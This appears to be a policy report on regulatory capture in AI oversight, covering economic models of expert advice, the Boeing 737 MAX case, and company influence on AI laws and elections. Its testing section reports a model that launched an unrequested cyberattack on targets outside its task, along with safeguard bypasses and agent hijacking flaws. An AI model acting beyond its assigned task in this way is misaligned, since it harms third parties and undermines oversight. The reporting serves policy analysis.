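Advice becomes more detailed as the two sides' interests converge. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) calculated that with a bias of 1/40, the expert can credibly distinguish four ranges of risk, and the average loss is only 0.0083.

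### What the regulator's own tests are worth

A rough test cuts the regulator's loss from 0.083 to 0.021 when it faces the more biased firm. With the less biased firm, the loss from delegation is already only 0.010, so the test doesn't help a regulator that relies on either the test or the firm alone. Even a perfect test would reduce that regulator's loss by at most 0.010.

So a regulator with a trustworthy industry has trouble justifying its own testing staff, and a finance ministry could reasonably cut them. If commercial pressure then pushed the firm's bias from 0.1 to 0.3, the loss from delegation would rise ninefold, from 0.010 to 0.090. The model assumes the regulator knows the bias and would take the decision back. A real regulator has to estimate the bias, and it would need some of its former testing staff to notice that the firm's decisions were getting worse.

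### When another expert helps

How much a regulator gains from consulting a rival firm depends on what the rival wants. Krishna and Morgan examined two experts who both know the truth, with the second speaking after hearing the first one's advice. If both are biased in the same direction, the regulator can learn no more from the two than from the less biased one alone. An expert who slightly understates a risk can count on another with similar interests to agree.

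If the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, unless both are extremists. The published version of the paper, *A Model Of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001), adds that a longer debate that allows rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

A regulator could also ask different firms about different issues. A decision about an AI model usually involves several, such as how dangerous the model is and how much a delay would cost. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when several experts advise on a question involving multiple issues, full disclosure is generally possible however large the conflict of interest. The regulator can ask each expert about the combinations of issues on which their interests agree.

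These results can break down when experts make mistakes. Some schemes punish experts whose reports differ, but honest experts' reports will also differ if each expert sees the truth with a small error. *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) avoids this problem by asking each expert for a different piece of the answer, neither of which is much use alone. The regulator can then come very close to the truth, and do better than by delegating to one expert, but only if the range of possible answers is large compared with the experts' biases. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) describes a setting where the decision-maker cannot learn the whole truth even from an unlimited number of experts.

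Frontier developers mostly share the same bias about the cost of safety tests, so a second developer's opinion adds little to the first's. A safety organisation has the opposite bias, but without access to the AI model it knows less than the developer, whereas the opposing experts in Krishna and Morgan's model are equally well informed. Giving a well-qualified critic that access could help a regulator more than hearing from several more developers.

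### Complexity and too much information

The political scientist Nolan McCarty argued in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's 2013 book, that agencies in complex fields depend on the industry for both facts and the skill to interpret them. Policy then moves towards what the industry wants, even if officials share the public's goals. Legislators who expect this may prefer not to regulate at all. In his account, the problem depends on the field's complexity relative to the agency's capacity, so a regulator that keeps all its staff can still fall behind if the technology advances faster than they learn.

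While McCarty's agency has too little information of its own, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's 2010 article *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* describes agencies that have more than they can use. To protect fairness, American law requires an agency to consider every significant comment on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignores one. A company that wants to keep its options open in court therefore has good reason to submit every argument and study it can find, and it doesn't have to pay for the time the agency spends reading them.

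The volume of information also drives other participants away, because an environmental group with two scientists cannot respond to thousands of pages. Wagner and two colleagues later studied 90 American rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry supplied about four-fifths of the comments, while public-interest groups commented on only about half of the rules. A company can cause this problem even if all the information it submits is accurate. In AI, a developer's published safety report on one model can exceed 200 pages, and the records of a single large test of AI agents are far longer than any official could read.

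Flooding and withholding both work because the regulator cannot judge what it receives. Von Knebel concludes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that regulators without enough money or staff become dependent more easily, and warns that temporary outside help can deepen the dependence if the regulator's own staff do not learn from it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration had let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work for decades, and the arrangement seemed to be working. American passenger airlines had no fatal crash between February 2009 and the 737 MAX's entry into service in 2017. In the model's terms, the manufacturers' bias looked small enough to make delegation sensible.

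However, the FAA had changed how it delegated this work. It used to choose individual engineers at a company, who reported to FAA staff. In 2005 it introduced a system in which the company selects and manages these people in a special unit, which the FAA supervises. Boeing's unit began operating in 2009 and grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45.

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the plane without training in a simulator, which is expensive for airlines. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training. Any feature that made the MAX seem different from its predecessor therefore threatened sales.

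One such feature was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. In the original design it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees, but in 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could activate repeatedly, and a faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger it.

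Over the same years, the FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing. It initially delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

Some FAA staff had information about MCAS that never reached the officials making the decisions. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA group that sets training requirements to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The group agreed, unaware that Boeing was making the system more powerful. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the inspector general found that important certification engineers did not.

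In 2012, Boeing also learned that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and that he judged the result catastrophic. The majority staff of the House transportation committee reported that Boeing did not tell the FAA. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test and did not report it either.

A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS. Lack of knowledge only partly explains the FAA's decisions between the crashes. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that without a correction the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

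The House committee's final report, in September 2020, blamed faulty engineering assumptions, concealment by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also found a conflict of interest in the delegation itself. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. In at least two cases, FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, over lightning protection on the 787 and rudder cable protection on the MAX. More expertise inside the FAA would not have changed those decisions, because the agency already had specialists and its managers overruled them.

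Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud. Because Boeing admitted to deception, the case is an imperfect example of industry influence without bad faith. But the deception worked because so few people at the FAA could have noticed it.

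Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people a company chooses for its unit, and companies may not interfere with their work. The agency must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain critical design questions. Congress kept delegation but tried to give the FAA enough knowledge to decide when to use it.

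The FAA took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019 and for each new 787 in 2022. After a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency limited MAX production to 38 planes a month. It has since loosened its control. It renewed the authority of Boeing's unit for three years from June 2025. On September 29, 2025, it began letting Boeing certify some MAX and 787 planes again, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors, and in October it raised the production limit to 42.

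Unlike the old arrangement, the alternation, which resembles the rotation of state and federal examiners in American banking, means the FAA could compare the defects it finds with those Boeing finds in similar planes. If Boeing consistently found fewer during its weeks, the agency would have direct evidence of the company's bias.

### Who has the knowledge in AI

The FAA could legally demand any document from Boeing. The American and British AI testing institutes have no such power over developers, and they started with little money and few people. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports about a dozen staff and $10 million at the American institute in its first year, and dozens of researchers and around £100 million in Britain. The American budget has hardly changed. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and about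 £66 million a year.

Pay makes it hard for either institute to compete with developers for technical staff. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, which is generous for the civil service. Most American federal salaries are capped just below $200,000. Developers have advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, plus shares that can be worth more than the salary. Some people accept lower pay because they care about the work or want early access to every company's models. An institute can hire good researchers on that basis, but it may struggle to replace many of them at once.

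Many of a regulator's best candidates will have worked for a developer. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano, whom the American institute (now CAISI) appointed head of AI safety in 2024, came from a non-profit research group he had founded after leaving OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Nobody has measured whether such moves affect test results, and the institutes publish too few results for the kind of comparison researchers made with patent examiners. A ban on hiring from developers, like the one the administration improvised when it replaced CAISI's director, would exclude many of the people able to do the job.

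Developers also own most of the equipment. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to companies. She gives no source for either figure, but similar ones appear in a 2025 study of AI supercomputers by the research group Epoch AI and in Stanford University's *AI Index*. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI, has about 5,400 advanced chips, while xAI had about 200,000 in one data centre by 2025.

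The gap in computing power matters less for testers than for developers, because testing a model takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it. But the gap limits research that might produce better tests. Hatheway notes that academics often depend on partnerships with companies for computing power, which affects the questions they ask. Even METR, a non-profit that tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, receives computing credits from the developers it works with.

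Access to the models themselves is the most serious constraint. CAISI had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it extended them to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, a role that fits poorly with being an independent examiner. An agreement to test a model also leaves open questions such as how long the testers have, whether they can switch off the safeguards and whether they can read the model's internal reasoning. A developer may use the term "government testing" for either a two-day test through the public interface or a two-month test with full access.

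However, developers lack the complete knowledge that the firm has in Sobel and Crawford's model, because nobody can yet measure a frontier model's risks reliably. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that models become too capable for the standard tests, that published results often omit their uncertainty, and that a certificate can go out of date when a developer changes the system.

The case for delegating decisions to firms is weaker when they also understand the risk poorly. Suppose the firm's best estimate of the risk is typically wrong by 0.25. If a firm with a bias of 0.1 made the decision, the regulator's expected loss would be 0.0725 (0.25² + 0.1²), hardly better than the 0.083 from guessing. Public research would then be much more valuable, because both sides could learn from it. Shared ignorance also gives government testers a realistic chance to lead in areas that companies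 have neglected, which would be much harder in an old industry like aircraft manufacturing.

### Findings that developers did not want

Government testers have already published results that embarrassed developers. In December 2025 the British institute reported that its researchers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested. It also reported that safeguards against one type of biological misuse had improved. Experts needed about ten minutes to find a way around them in one model, and more than seven hours in a model released six months later.

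A result from September 2026 was more damaging. According to The Next Web, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that the model sometimes carried out a cyberattack that nobody had asked for. It tampered with software that other systems relied on, hitting targets outside its assigned task. Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute published this about a new flagship product even though it needed OpenAI's cooperation, which suggests that dependence on voluntary access does not always stop a tester from publishing damaging results.

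For that test, the institute supplied the simulated network and staff who knew what to look for, while OpenAI provided the model before release and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. With the filters on, the testers might have learned only how well the filters worked. OpenAI could legally have refused to provide early access or to switch off the filters.

CAISI could evaluate DeepSeek's models in September 2025 without the company's permission because their weights were public. It found the models less capable than leading American ones and much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. The evaluation demonstrates CAISI's technical competence but provides little evidence that it is independent of American developers, because criticism of a Chinese competitor suited both them and the administration.

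In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed a third kind of result. CAISI's testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a known weakness, the flaws would have let an attacker take control of the agent about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day. The company wanted the testers to succeed because attackers might otherwise have found the flaws first. Developers have much less reason to welcome the discovery of a problem that they cannot fix quickly and that could delay a release. Outsiders see only the findings that someone chose to publish, so they cannot tell how often the institutes have found such problems and kept them private.

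## How much influence have AI companies had on AI rules so far?

Influence over a law is easier to trace than influence over a private model test, because legislatures publish successive drafts and companies often publish the letters they send. Anyone can compare a company's requests with the final text. A match does not prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which also requires a shift away from the public interest and evidence that the industry's actions helped cause that shift.

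### What experts reported in 2024

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, and to people at universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then employed by a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

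| Channel | Interviews naming it | What it means, or an example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research and supplying its computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
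| Status | 7 | Presenting engineers in industry as the only real experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing journalists and what they publish |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's promise to fund opponents of "misguided" regulation |
| Information overload | 1 | A mass of industry comments on federal AI risk guidelines |

The counts show how many experts had noticed each channel of influence, not how strong it was, so a channel that is hard to notice would score low. Showing the experts a list may also have prompted answers they would not have volunteered. Most of them did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warned against concluding that it had while the rules were still under debate.

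The interviews also predate most current AI rules. No expert suggested that companies were trying to shape the structure of the regulator itself, but by 2026 Anthropic had sent Congress a draft law naming the Commerce Department, and Google was promoting an industry-funded body.

Wei and colleagues reported that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and this observation has held up. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for an agency to license powerful models. The next month Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems like its own as inherently high-risk. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

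### Safety research as an argument against rules

Companies can also use real safety work to argue for fewer legal duties. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) uses legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technology that helps a firm avoid an existing law and efforts to change what the law will be. Its examples of avoidance include encryption and synthetic data, which companies can use to argue that data-protection rules don't apply. Commenting on the draft EU AI Act, Google said that prioritizing privacy-enhancing technology would make it hard to show compliance with the draft's requirements for training data.

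Yew and Judge's examples of change include model evaluations. OpenAI told the American government in 2023 that methods for assessing risk were "nascent" and that public effort should go towards developing them. Amodei wrote in 2024 that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that claims like these draw attention towards voluntary standards that companies control.

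But the claim about evaluations was true, and is still largely true. Yew and Judge say they are not arguing that the technologies fail to protect people. Their paper identifies an effect that safety work can have, but does not show that a company did the work for that purpose or that a legislator weakened a rule because of it. Immature tests could equally justify a law that funds public research and gives officials access to models.

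Governments make similar arguments themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that companies and governments both justify dismantling rules by claiming that a country must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race, a claim it calls "Regulation Sacrifice". A president who already believes this may weaken rules without being lobbied, so any account of a weak American rule has to consider the president's own beliefs as an alternative explanation to industry influence.

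### Who supplies the evidence in public comments

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that companies supplied less technical evidence in formal consultations than other groups did, which suggests that information capture does not work mainly through those consultations. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing very short submissions and mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract every citation, then compared groups while adjusting for the length of each comment.

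Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, which may mean companies leave the legal argument to their associations.

Businesses were also no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Thirty-eight organisations, 5% of the commenters, made 55% of all self-citations. Of these, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed.

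Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone provide little support for the idea of information capture, but their study was narrow. They counted citations, so a company could have supplied important evidence by describing its own unpublished test results and still scored zero. They also left out reports attached to comments and did not test whether agencies acted on what they received. Earlier research they cite found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules in other fields of regulation.

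### California's vetoed bill

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Early versions would also have created a state office for frontier models, treated false safety statements to that office as perjury, and let the attorney general seek penalties before any harm occurred.

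In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted legislators to drop the new office and focus enforcement on companies whose negligence had led to a catastrophe. In August legislators removed the office and the perjury provision and sharply limited the attorney general's power to act before harm occurred. Wiener said the changes responded to Anthropic and others in the industry, though Anthropic had not got everything it asked for. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

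This is the clearest documented case of a frontier developer changing a safety bill. Whether it was capture depends on whether the change served the public interest. Penalties that apply only after a disaster may come too late to prevent it, and may never be paid if the disaster bankrupts the company. But a small new office writing detailed rules for immature tests might have done little good. Reasonable people disagreed about this at the time, so the episode shows influence but does not establish capture.

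OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors opposed even the amended bill, and they got what they wanted when Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. But Nancy Pelosi, other California Democrats in Congress and some prominent academics had also opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, had supported it, as had more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies.

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it regulated models by size and cost, and would have missed smaller models used in dangerous settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies to the largest models. That casts some doubt on his explanation, but doesn't show why he vetoed SB 1047.

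### The law that replaced it

SB 53 requires less than the vetoed bill, SB 1047. Developers must publish safety plans and report incidents, but the law creates no liability for harm their models cause. Wiener based much of SB 53 on a report by an expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto, so some of the difference between the two bills came from academics.

Legislators also weakened SB 53 during drafting. The July 2025 version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September. The expert group had written favourably about outside assessment, so its report does not explain the removal. Opposition from trade associations may explain it, as may worry that qualified auditors would not exist in time or fear of a second veto. Without a record of who asked for the change and why, the evidence of industry capture is incomplete.

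In August 2025, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It got a small part of this. The final law lets California accept an equivalent federal standard, but only for incident reports, and the European code doesn't count. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. It already published a safety plan, so the law required little change from it. A former congressional staffer had told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them.

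Two other California bills, carried over from 2025 into 2026, deal with outside checks on developers. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers some legal protection against injury lawsuits if a private body had certified their models. Fathom, a non-profit, promoted the idea. Developers would have gained valuable protection from a proposal they did not originate, which shows why a rule's benefit to the industry is weak evidence that the industry influenced it. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by them.

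### New York's last-minute rewrite

The RAISE Act changed more between its passage and its final form. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to amend it.

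The amended law drops the ban on release, which was the original's strongest rule, and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as do California's strictest duties. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and creates the new office inside the state's financial regulator to enforce the remaining rules.

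Technology trade groups and investors had campaigned against the original bill. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, had announced in November that it would target the bill's author, Assemblyman Alex Bores, in his race for Congress. These efforts meet the requirement of deliberate action, but it is less certain that they caused the changes to the bill. Hochul wanted New York's rules to resemble California's, and about eight days before she signed, President Trump had ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws. She might have preferred a law that resembled another state's for that reason alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the final version.

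This episode comes closest of the American ones to corrosive capture, because the ban Hochul dropped addressed the danger directly. A critic would still have to show that she would have kept it if companies had stayed silent.

### The European code and the delay

In Europe, independent experts drafted the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent advocate of AI safety, co-chaired the group on systemic risk. About a thousand organisations and individuals took part, but developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, argued that this gave developers privileged access.

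Google and Meta criticised the early drafts of the code in February 2025. Google objected particularly to outside testing of models and to some of the copyright provisions. The third draft, published in March, moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that developers had to assess to those they might consider, and it allowed more exceptions to outside testing. The final code of July 2025 kept outside testing for the riskiest models, unless the developer can show that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or is unable to find qualified evaluators.

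The companies therefore got exceptions to a rule they had wanted to remove. The exceptions may also have resulted from pressure by the American government, which criticised the code in April 2025, or from the AI Act itself, since a code can't add duties that the law doesn't support. Most leading developers signed the code, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta would have had little reason to refuse if it had captured the drafting.

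The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its technology laws, gave industry a much clearer win. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. In November the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The law that came into force in July 2026 delayed most of those duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

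The delay happened at least partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadline for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, and many member states had not yet appointed their authorities. The companies had also asked for a pause in the rules for general-purpose models but did not get one. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as planned. The delay helped banks, employers and manufacturers more than frontier developers.

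### Requests that governments refused

The industry's largest defeat in Congress came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. OpenAI had asked the White House that March for relief from state rules, and Meta, Google and many investors wanted a single federal framework. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Supporters tried and failed to include it in the annual defence bill that December. A few days later, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, which gave the industry part of what it wanted but cannot repeal a state statute.

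The companies have also lost disputes with the executive branch. In June 2026, federal officials improvised restrictions on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although no law required either company to submit them. The two firms helped to rewrite a California bill but could not prevent these federal restrictions.

These refusals suggest that AI companies don't control AI policy, though they may still influence its details. Removing an audit requirement from a state bill attracts much less attention than a 99 to 1 vote on a famous provision. Companies also rarely want the same thing. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, which allowed senators to vote against the investors without appearing to oppose AI.

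### Lobbying and election money

Until recently, frontier developers spent modest amounts on federal lobbying. According to their disclosure reports, OpenAI spent $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025, while Anthropic's spending rose from $720,000 to about $3.1 million. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $24 million and then $26 million, and Google's parent company spent well over $10 million each year. None of these totals separates lobbying on AI safety rules from lobbying on tax, trade or government contracts. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI issues in Washington in 2023.

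The 2026 midterm elections involved far more money, much of it from donors who disagreed with each other. Leading the Future, whose main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports a single permissive federal framework. Public First supports stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported before the vote that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million raised by Public First's political fund. Anthropic's share was about thirteen times what it spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta financed separate groups for state elections, and the New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million.

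NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for the two main networks from shortly after the election, when a few races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

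Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its power, because many of its candidates held safe seats. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays reporting by WIRED. The most expensive loss was that of Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* attributes the $4.8 million to one of the network's committees and a second group, Building the Future. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes that group as closely linked to Leading the Future.

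Bores's defeat in June doesn't clearly show what AI money can do to a legislator, although it became the standard example. Public First spent almost twice as much to support him as Leading the Future spent to defeat him, and he might have lost anyway, or lost by more without the help. The defeat also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees, and another major donor distanced himself from the group.

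Both networks had largely stopped spending on candidates by the autumn. The Intercept found that they had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Voters' views help to explain the retreat. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, so politicians who worried about losing those voters had less reason to fear a donor.

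The results cannot show whether the money changes how legislators vote, because donors usually back people who already agree with them. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reported in May that Leading the Future was supporting Representative Obernolte. He introduced the FRONTIER Act that summer, but he had already worked on AI policy for years. On the other side, Public First helped elect Wiener to the House after he wrote the California law that Anthropic endorsed.

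Deterrence would leave even less trace. If a state legislator saw $8 million spent against Bores and decided not to introduce a bill, there would be no vote or defeat to record. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted by Daily Caller News Foundation, thinks the spending was meant to deter legislators. Money can also buy access, which matters most to people who want to stop legislation, because a federal bill can fail in the House, in the Senate or at the president's desk. The first good test will be whether members who received money from either network vote differently from similar members who did not.

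### When a company asks for regulation

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he predicted that testing before release would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which collects his statements, is sympathetic to his concern that expensive regulation would keep out new companies. Open-source developers also worry about a duty to withdraw a model, because they could not comply with it.

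The charge, which is Stigler's theory applied to AI, fits the rules passed so far poorly, although regulated industries have done what it describes. The revenue thresholds in California and New York exempt nearly every start-up. Legislators amended SB 1047 so that a developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. Only three interviewees in Wei and colleagues' study discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, and one of them said that barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars.

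The charge could apply better to future rules. A licensing system with a long queue would hurt a new developer more than an established one, even if the law treated them identically, because the new company has no revenue from older products while it waits. The same cost is also a smaller burden for a large firm. Suppose a mandatory test costs $20 million. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion, but more than 3% for one with $600 million, which is just over the threshold in the state laws.

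Wei and colleagues point out that people who accuse others of capture may have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in AI start-ups gain from weak rules just as an established developer might gain from strict ones. Neither side's motives show whether its argument is right.

Some critics who want strict regulation also distrust the companies' support for it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. His newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), adds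 that bank examiners have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, a power that does not back an evaluator invited in by a company.

The best evidence that a company sincerely supports regulation would be its backing a rule that burdens it more than its rivals, or accepting that burden before any rule exists. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weak evidence, since the law mostly required what the company already did. Its opposition to the federal moratorium on state laws is somewhat better evidence, because it left Anthropic exposed to stricter state rules. OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 looks weak in hindsight, given what Altman told senators in 2025.

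### Amodei's proposals of November 30

Amodei's most detailed request for regulation came on November 30, 2026, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists five elements that he wants in a federal law:

- risk assessments before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block an unsafe model
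- outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's
- a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successors
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further

This goes further than the aviation-style testing he proposed in June, because it covers what companies do with a model before it goes on sale.

The waiting period is the most unusual element. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now keeps each model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The law would therefore make Anthropic wait at least four times as long as it now chooses to. The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused general releases of new frontier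 models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

A compulsory wait might not help Anthropic, even if it is the leading developer. A wait that delayed every developer equally would keep a company that is three months ahead three months ahead. But using a model to build its successor should speed up progress, so the leader's advantage should grow without a wait. In that case, a wait would hurt the leader more than its followers. If foreign developers didn't have to wait, they would also catch up. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so a wait of two to three months would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead.

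Opponents of regulation attacked the essay within a day. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could stop it. He also argued that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the outside evaluators would come from a network of organisations tied to Anthropic by money and friendship. It presents this as an effort to control the whole industry but doesn't show that it is one. The concern about the evaluators' independence is reasonable, because few organisations can test frontier models and many of their staff know people at the developers. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, called the response outside Anthropic "chilly".

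Others thought the proposals too weak. Representative Casar said Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that careful management can make the risk acceptably small and judged even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. He also reported that Amodei wants the five elements to be a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. That position separates Anthropic from Leading the Future's donors. A company that wanted Congress to protect it with a weak national rule would normally want the override too.

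No legislature has adopted the proposals, so there is no decision yet to test against the standard of proof for capture. The five elements would also cost Anthropic very different amounts. It has already accepted outside evaluators, but government power to block training would be new and expensive. If Congress passes the parts Anthropic already follows but drops the power to block training, the company's letters and meetings during the drafting would show whether it fought to keep that power or accepted its removal.

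## Would a body paid for by the industry and supervised by government do better?

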